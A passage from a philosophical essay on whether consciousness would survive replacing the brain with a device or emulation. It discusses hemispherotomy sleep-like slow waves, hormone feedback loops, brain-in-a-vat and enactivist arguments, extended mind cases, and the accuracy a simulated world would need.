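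In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, used electrical recordings from the scalp, which are a more established guide to whether someone is conscious. They compared recordings made before and after surgery in ten children while they were awake. Seven had a whole hemisphere disconnected, and the other three had a large part of one disconnected. The later recordings were made about seven months to nearly three years after the operation.

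Their main measure was how steeply the power of the brain's electrical rhythms falls as frequency rises. On a graph with logarithmic scales the fall is roughly a straight line, so that

log *P*(*f*) = *a* + *s* log *f*

where *P* is the power at frequency *f*, *a* is a constant and *s* is the slope, called the spectral exponent. If *s* is −1, power at 16 cycles per second is one-sixteenth of the power at 1 cycle per second. If *s* is −2, it is 1/256. Steeper slopes, with relatively more power in slow waves, are typical of deep sleep and anesthesia.

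After surgery, the slope became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared the slopes with recordings from 44 healthy children. The average slope in the isolated cortex fell between those of two stages of deeper sleep, while the slope in the connected hemisphere resembled that of wakefulness. So each child had one hemisphere awake and one in something like deep sleep, possibly for years. Activity in the isolated cortex differed from normal sleep in that it had no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer.

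Colombo and colleagues tentatively conclude that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. That seems the best reading, but slow waves do not guarantee unconsciousness. Colombo and colleagues cite a survey in which people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported no experience only about 70 percent of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can also have large slow waves while awake and conscious.

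If the isolated cortex is unconscious, then the oxygen, glucose and hormones it still receives through the blood are not enough to keep it conscious. The surgery cut off signals from the body, but it also cut the cortex's connections to the brainstem and thalamus, so the case doesn't show that bodily signals are necessary. In a healthy person, the brainstem releases chemicals that keep the cortex awake, and slow waves appear when it stops. Colombo and colleagues attribute the slowing in the isolated cortex mainly to the loss of input from these deeper regions, because the connected hemisphere also lost its links to the other hemisphere and did not slow significantly.

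The brainstem and thalamus are inside the skull, so a replacement for the whole brain would include working versions of both. To find out whether such a brain also needed signals from the body, researchers would have to remove those signals and leave the brainstem's own activity alone. The children's surgery removed both the body's signals and the brainstem's activity.

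## Which parts of the body and surroundings must be kept or replaced along with the brain?

The digital brain could be connected to the patient's own body, an artificial body, or a simulated body in a simulated world. It could also run with no connections at all.

| Operation | Body | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Brain swap | The patient's own | The ordinary world |
| Brain-and-body swap | Artificial | The ordinary world |
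| Full emulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Isolated emulation | None | None |

Chalmers's fading qualia argument covers only replacing the brain with chips, because he leaves the body in place throughout. Someone who accepts it needs a further argument to conclude that consciousness would survive without the body.

Full emulation is easier than a brain swap in one respect, because a digital brain in a real body has to keep up with that body, whereas a simulated person and world can run at any speed as long as they run together. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, an online essay, imagines both inside a single grid of simple cells with no input or output. If the grid ran a thousand times too slowly, a simulated second would take about 17 minutes, but the person could not notice because the simulated clocks would be slow too. The essay treats some kind of environment as necessary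 for conscious experience.

Organizational invariance implies only that an isolated emulation would experience whatever the original brain would have experienced without any input. Nobody knows what that is, because no patient has lost every signal from the body. The meaning of "no input" is also unclear, because it is normal for a nerve to be silent but an emergency for blood sugar to read zero. An emulation that faithfully copied the brain's response to glucose would go straight into a coma. To keep it awake, engineers would have to feed it normal readings for sugar, oxygen and temperature, which would already be a very crude simulated body.

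### A brain that cannot detect cortisol

Suppose surgeons give a woman a substitute brain that handles every nerve signal correctly but has no sensor for cortisol. Her old brain triggered the release of cortisol, detected the hormone in her blood, and triggered less as the level rose. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, describe this loop as part of the system by which the brain controls its own supply of glucose. The new brain can still trigger the release, but its builders have set it to operate as if her cortisol were always at its resting level.

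In a simplified model, half the cortisol in her blood disappears each hour. Her glands add an amount equal to a stress signal minus a quarter of the level that her brain detects or assumes. With a stress signal of 15, the level stays at 20 with either brain. Then she has a bad day, and the signal doubles to 30.

| Hours of stress | Cortisol with the old brain | Cortisol with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
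| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 39.7 | 46.3 |
| Eventually | 40 | 50 |

Doctors who tested her on a calm day would find nothing wrong. Under stress, her body's chemistry would be normal for the first hour and then drift from what it would have been with her old brain. Her behavior may change before her chemistry does. Extra cortisol tends to impair recall in healthy people, so after an hour her old brain might have struggled to remember a name that the substitute produces at once.

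Since the substitute would make her behave differently under stress, it is not an isomorph of her brain by Chalmers's standard, so the principle of organizational invariance gives her no reason to expect the same experiences. She could still be conscious, and she might be no worse off in an exam.

A cortisol sensor would solve the problem, and Chalmers's argument doesn't rule one out, since his chips take in chemicals as well as electrical signals. But he keeps the chemistry only at the edge of the silicon region, while blood carries the hormone to every part of a living brain. The builders would have to measure cortisol where it enters the head and send the reading to every simulated region that has receptors for it.

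### What the interface would have to sense and release

Cortisol is one of many substances that the brain both responds to and helps control. Cosmelli and Thompson mention similar loops for glucose, salts and water. The rough list below adds some textbook physiology to their examples to show which loops matter when replacing a brain.

| What the device must sense | What it must send or release |
|---|---|
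| Sight, sound, touch and the other senses, through nerves | Commands to the muscles |
| Blood pressure, through nerves | Commands to the heart and blood vessels |
| Carbon dioxide in the blood | Commands to the breathing muscles |
| Cortisol | A hormone that makes the pituitary gland stimulate the adrenal glands |
| Glucose and insulin | Nerve signals that raise adrenaline and reduce insulin |
| Salt concentration of the blood | Vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water |
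| Body temperature | Commands to sweat, shiver or redirect blood |
| Thyroid and sex hormones | Hormones that control the pituitary gland |
| Immune signals | Nerve signals and hormones that restrain inflammation |

Several entries on the right are chemicals, so a purely electrical connection would not be enough. For example, the hypothalamus controls much of the pituitary by releasing hormones into tiny blood vessels that run between the two. Surgeons could replace the pituitary as well to avoid connecting the device to these vessels, but the device would then have to release the pituitary's hormones into the general circulation. Unless surgeons replace the whole body, some artificial part has to exchange chemicals with a living one.

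Removing the old brain also changes the blood. Cosmelli and Thompson note that the brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. A substitute that ran on a battery would not take glucose from the blood as the brain did. It would have to adjust its signals to the liver and pancreas, and perhaps its owner's appetite, so even a good interface could not copy all of the old brain's signals.

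### If the signals are the same

Why should it matter where the signals come from? Draw an edge around the brain, let *x* be the state of everything inside it and *u* everything that crosses the edge inward, and let *f* be the physical rule that gives the next state:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ)

If two brains start in the same state and receive the same *u* at every moment, the rule gives them the same state at every later moment. This holds whether a heart, a pump or a computer produced *u*. Philosophers say that the signals at the edge "screen off" their causes. If experience depends only on what happens inside the edge, anything that supplies the same signals will preserve it.

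In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) attribute the view that a brain in the right state is enough for experience to Thomas Metzinger and Ned Block, among others. Metzinger writes that a suitably stimulated brain in a vat could have exactly the experience of someone reading his book. Block goes further and says that even a brain formed by chance from stray particles would, if it were in the right state, have the corresponding experience.

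The argument works only if *u* includes everything that crosses the edge, and the substitute without a cortisol sensor doesn't meet that condition. The source of the signals must also respond to the brain. If the woman looks left instead of right, a recording of the signals she would have received from the right will immediately be wrong. Thompson and Cosmelli point out that most of the brain's inputs result from its own activity, which is partly random and very sensitive to small differences. The activity of two brains that start alike and receive the same inputs can therefore diverge, and each brain will then need different signals.

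Thompson and Cosmelli use this point to defend the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who suspects that a brain in a vat might have some kind of mind but not a normal one. Lawrence Shapiro had asked how that could be if the inputs were exactly the same. They answer that nobody could match the inputs so exactly. That may be true, but Shapiro asked what would follow if someone did.

The premise that experience depends only on what happens inside the edge is harder to justify. Suppose a pulse counter attached to a turnstile counts passengers. If an engineer moves the wire to a clock that sends pulses at the same times, the counter goes through the same states and still lights up at every eighth pulse, but it no longer counts passengers. Screening off guarantees only that the counter's internal states stay the same. Properties that depend on what the counter is connected to can change, and someone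 might hold that seeing a red apple is such a property.

A defender can reply with a version of the fading argument. Suppose surgeons replace the woman's heart, then her stomach, then her limbs, with parts that exchange the same signals with her brain. If her experience depended on the flesh itself, it would change or fade, but she would still judge that it was the same. Anyone who thinks a clear-headed person could not be so wrong should conclude that the signals are enough. But the doubts about Joe's introspection apply to hers too.

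### Would a working vat be a body?

Cosmelli and Thompson ask what it would take to build a vat that could keep a brain alive. The brain needs a pump, a supply of oxygen, and a fluid with the right sugars, salts and proteins. Active regions need extra blood almost immediately, so the vessels must respond to chemical signals from the cells around them. Because the brain's needs depend on its recent activity, no fixed program could meet them, so the vat and the brain must regulate each other.

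Normal perception makes the task harder. A device that replaced the eyes would have to stimulate each fiber of the optic nerve correctly and update the image every time the brain tried to move the eyes. Cosmelli and Thompson think the brain would need real sense organs and muscles under its own control. They cite modeling work by Vladimir Brezina and colleagues on how the sea slug *Aplysia* feeds. The slug's muscles respond slowly and in ways that depend on their history, so muscles and nerves produce the movements together, and neither fully controls the other. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a vat that worked would be a substitute body.

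Much of this concerns keeping tissue alive, which a digital brain would not need, since it has no cells that need more blood when they are active. But it would still have the old brain's dispositions. It would expect a faster pulse after it signaled the heart to speed up, and if the returning signals did not change, it would respond as a brain does when something is badly wrong. So the practical conclusion holds for digital brains too, at least for those meant to go on as before.

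The body could be necessary for experience without being part of it. A diver would soon lose consciousness without a breathing apparatus that responds to every breath, but few people would say that the diver's thoughts occur partly in the apparatus. Cosmelli and Thompson answer that nobody has a clear criterion for separating what causes consciousness from what constitutes it. They say that where every variable in a system affects every other, there may be no smaller part that is sufficient for consciousness. They take the brain and the vat together to be the system sufficient for subjective experience.

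In their later paper, Thompson and Cosmelli support this with a test from Susan Hurley. To show that only internal factors matter, we must hold them constant while varying the external ones. This is possible only if the internal factors can be "unplugged" from one set of surroundings and plugged into another. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that the brain can't be unplugged from the body in this way, so scientists should not try to explain consciousness by the brain alone.

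They concede, however, that the same brain states might still guarantee the same experiences, even if nobody could ever run the experiment. This matters to a patient, who wants to keep having those experiences rather than find the best explanation of consciousness. The body and surroundings could be essential to that explanation and still be replaceable, just as scientists can't explain the tides without the moon, but a boat would rise just as far on water raised by pumps.

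Thompson and Cosmelli also make the stronger claim that a brain without a body would not experience anything. They compare it to a stomach without a body, which might go through all its usual internal states but would not be digesting anything. If experience is an activity of the whole organism, screening off fails, because the brain's internal states would not be enough for experience. But the comparison doesn't show that experience is a whole-organism activity, and Chalmers had used digestion as a contrast with consciousness.

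The philosopher Jesse Prinz gives a reason to think that the physical basis of consciousness lies entirely in the brain. Nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity follows the content and timing of experience, and people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that the subjects in studies of such cells are already awake and conscious, so the studies identify what makes one experience different from another, but not what makes the subject conscious. The body might therefore contribute to consciousness, but this reply is not evidence that it does.

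Even if Thompson and Cosmelli are right, the patient may be able to have an artificial body. They say the substitute must resemble our body in its functional organization but need not be made of the same material. A functionalist could accept this and apply organizational invariance to the whole body instead of the brain alone. But Thompson and Cosmelli also require the system to sustain itself and to control the flow of energy and matter through it. A robot that found its own power and repaired itself might qualify. A full emulation on a server would only simulate a metabolism while relying on others to supply its electricity, so they have reason to reject it.

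Stapleton argues in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* that some details of our physiology also matter fundamentally to cognition and consciousness. On her view, an artificial system that thinks as we do must have an internal body as well as arms and eyes. A patient who accepts this view should want artificial glands and a gut, or at least something that performs their functions.

### Does seeing include the thing seen?

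Some philosophers would draw the boundary beyond the skin. In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) defends an enactive view, on which perceiving is something we do, not something that happens inside us. His model is a blind person who explores a cluttered room by tapping, taking in the space over time through skillful movement. Noë has also written that an exact copy of his brain that existed only for an instant would have no experience.

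On some theories, consciousness depends on the whole animal's interaction with its surroundings. *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* discusses evidence from devices that turn images into touch as support for these theories. A blind person wears a camera connected to a pad that presses or tingles on the back or tongue. After some practice, the person may stop noticing the touches and begin to perceive objects at a distance, and will duck when someone throws a ball. This happens only if the person moves the camera and learns how the touches change as it moves.

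Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, replies that the movements may have served only to train the brain. People need a piano to learn a piece, but they can later imagine playing it without one. Once the brain has adapted to the camera, its own activity might be enough for the experience.

Clark thinks the enactivists have one promising argument. An experience may require a particular sequence of brain states, and perhaps only the right interaction with the body and world can produce that sequence. Noë suggests, for instance, that it might be biologically impossible to experience the exact flavor of a wine without rolling liquid across a tongue. Clark answers that something can drive a process without being part of it. A television signal determines every change in the picture, but the transmitter is not part of the machinery in the set that makes the picture.

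Clark also rejects the usual argument on his own side, which many philosophers accept, that a brain in a vat shows the body isn't part of the basis of experience. If the vat does everything the body did, its success can't show that the body's contribution was inessential. Clark imagines a vat that makes up for damage to MT, a brain area needed to see motion. The patient sees movement again, but nobody would conclude that MT plays no part in normal vision. If the usual argument worked, one could also put a single neuron in a sufficiently elaborate vat and conclude that the rest of the brain is unnecessary.

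Whether a patient's body is part of the basis of her experience or only supplies signals is a problem for the theory. But if a device does everything her body did, a functionalist can expect her experience to survive in either case.

Clark's own reason for keeping experience in the head is about speed. Some theories of consciousness require groups of neurons to synchronize to within a few thousandths of a second. Clark argues, following Chris Eliasmith, that the body is too slow to take part. It acts as a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones, as a wall lets through a neighbor's bass but not the treble. For a simple filter with time constant τ, the fraction of a signal at frequency *f* that gets through is

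1 / √(1 + (2π*f*τ)²)

A muscle with a time constant of 50 milliseconds passes about 95 percent of a signal at one cycle per second but only 8 percent of one at 40 cycles per second. If experience depends on the fast rhythms, muscles can influence it only as an outside input.

Clark says that the machinery of consciousness is "probably" in the head. The "probably" is needed because his argument depends on the theories about timing, which may be wrong. Thompson and Cosmelli object that not everything outside the brain is slow, since light passes through the eye much faster than the brain can build up coordinated activity. They add that individual experiences come and go against a slowly changing background of wakefulness, and Clark's argument doesn't rule out that the body sustains that background. Clark limits his conclusion to ordinary people in 2009, because a fast enough link between a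 brain and a machine might one day extend the basis of experience beyond the head.

Chalmers had suggested a similar explanation, which appealed to speed and capacity. Vold, in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, argued that foreseeable technology would undermine it. Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, agrees that it fails, since a huge amount of information reaches the eye very quickly. His new explanation is that conscious information must be *directly* available for controlling thought and action, whereas information in the world has to pass through the eye and the visual cortex first.

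### The notebook and the radio link

Clark and Chalmers have long accepted that parts of the mind other than consciousness can extend into the world. In their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind", Otto, a man whose memory is failing, writes what he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. They argue that some of his beliefs are partly in the notebook. If so, a surgeon who replaced Otto's brain perfectly but threw away the notebook would destroy some of his beliefs, though any headache he had would feel the same.

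Chalmers now defines the extended mind thesis as the claim that outside objects can be part of a person's mind because the person interacts with them through perception and action. He contrasts Otto with Clark's example of Diva, who loses the ability to divide after brain damage and regains it when doctors connect an external silicon circuit to her brain. Even opponents of the thesis accept that Diva's circuit can be part of her thinking.

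Diva's case is more relevant to brain replacement than Otto's. Chalmers sees no reason why a circuit outside the skull couldn't support consciousness if it has the right direct connections. A substitute brain could therefore be kept in a hospital basement and communicate with the patient's body by radio, as long as the delay was short enough. Radio signals travel 100 kilometers in about a third of a millisecond, so distances within a city would add little delay.

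### Marchal's generalized brain

Marchal avoids choosing among these boundaries. His hypothesis is about "my parts", and a clause in the definition lets the patient count as parts whatever they consider themselves to be. The generalized brain, meaning everything a machine must emulate for the patient to survive, might be the organ in the skull, the body, or the body and the room. He allows that it could be the whole Milky Way.

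An enactivist could therefore say yes to Marchal's doctor. If seeing an apple involves the apple, the doctor has to emulate the apple too. People have to refuse only if they think no emulation, however large, would be enough, perhaps because experience requires living cells.

In an online exchange, Brent Meeker objected that the theory seemed to require the substitution to include the environment, though perhaps only a representative local sample of it. Marchal (2019) accepted this and called it a strength. Most versions of mechanism assume that substitution at some high level, such as the network of neurons, is enough. His reasoning is supposed to work even if the doctor must emulate the entire universe to an enormous number of decimal places, so whatever he proves will also hold for the less demanding versions.

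Including more of the body and surroundings in the generalized brain makes the hypothesis safer but less useful. If the generalized brain is the body, a doctor can replace it and the patient can go home. If it also includes her house, she can go home only in a simulation. If it is the entire universe, there is nowhere outside it to perform the operation and no original world for her to return to. The hypothesis is then only that a computer could in principle reproduce the universe, which has little to do with medicine. Marchal said in the same exchange that if the only possible artificial brain were the whole physical universe, mechanism would be wrong for all practical purposes. He thinks the success of biology and physics counts against that extreme.

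### How accurate must a simulated world be?

Marchal's argument needs simulated surroundings to pass for real ones only for a limited time. How much detail is enough for a patient depends on the goal. Suppose the engineers want the simulated world to develop exactly as the real one would have done. If small errors double every *d* days, a simulation that starts with an error ε will stay within a tolerance *L* for

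*T* = *d* log₂(*L*/ε)

If errors in a weather forecast double every day, and the forecast is useless once the error is as large as the quantity being predicted, then a starting error of one part in a thousand gives about 10 days of useful forecasting, one part in a million gives about 20, and one part in a billion gives about 30. Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only another 10 days, so no finite precision keeps the forecast useful forever.

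A patient doesn't need that kind of accuracy. Her simulated surroundings only have to be believable and consistent, because she can't compare them with what she would have experienced otherwise. If it rains in the simulation on a day that would have been sunny, she won't notice the difference. A simulated desk needs little detail while she sits at it, but far more if she examines it with a microscope.

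Thompson and Cosmelli cite Daniel Dennett's point that nobody could store the right sensations in advance for every possibility, since the list, like Blockhead's table, would be impossibly long. The engineers would have to run a model of the world that computes what she sees as she moves.

A poor simulation of her surroundings would probably not end her consciousness. If the trees looked like cardboard, she would notice and be alarmed, as a conscious person would be. The yes doctor hypothesis would fail in her case because she noticed a change, but the scenery would be the cause. Errors in her simulated body are more serious. A distant mountain can remain a rough outline until she walks toward it, but her simulated adrenal glands have to work correctly all the time, because cortisol affects what she remembers even when she isn't paying attention to it.
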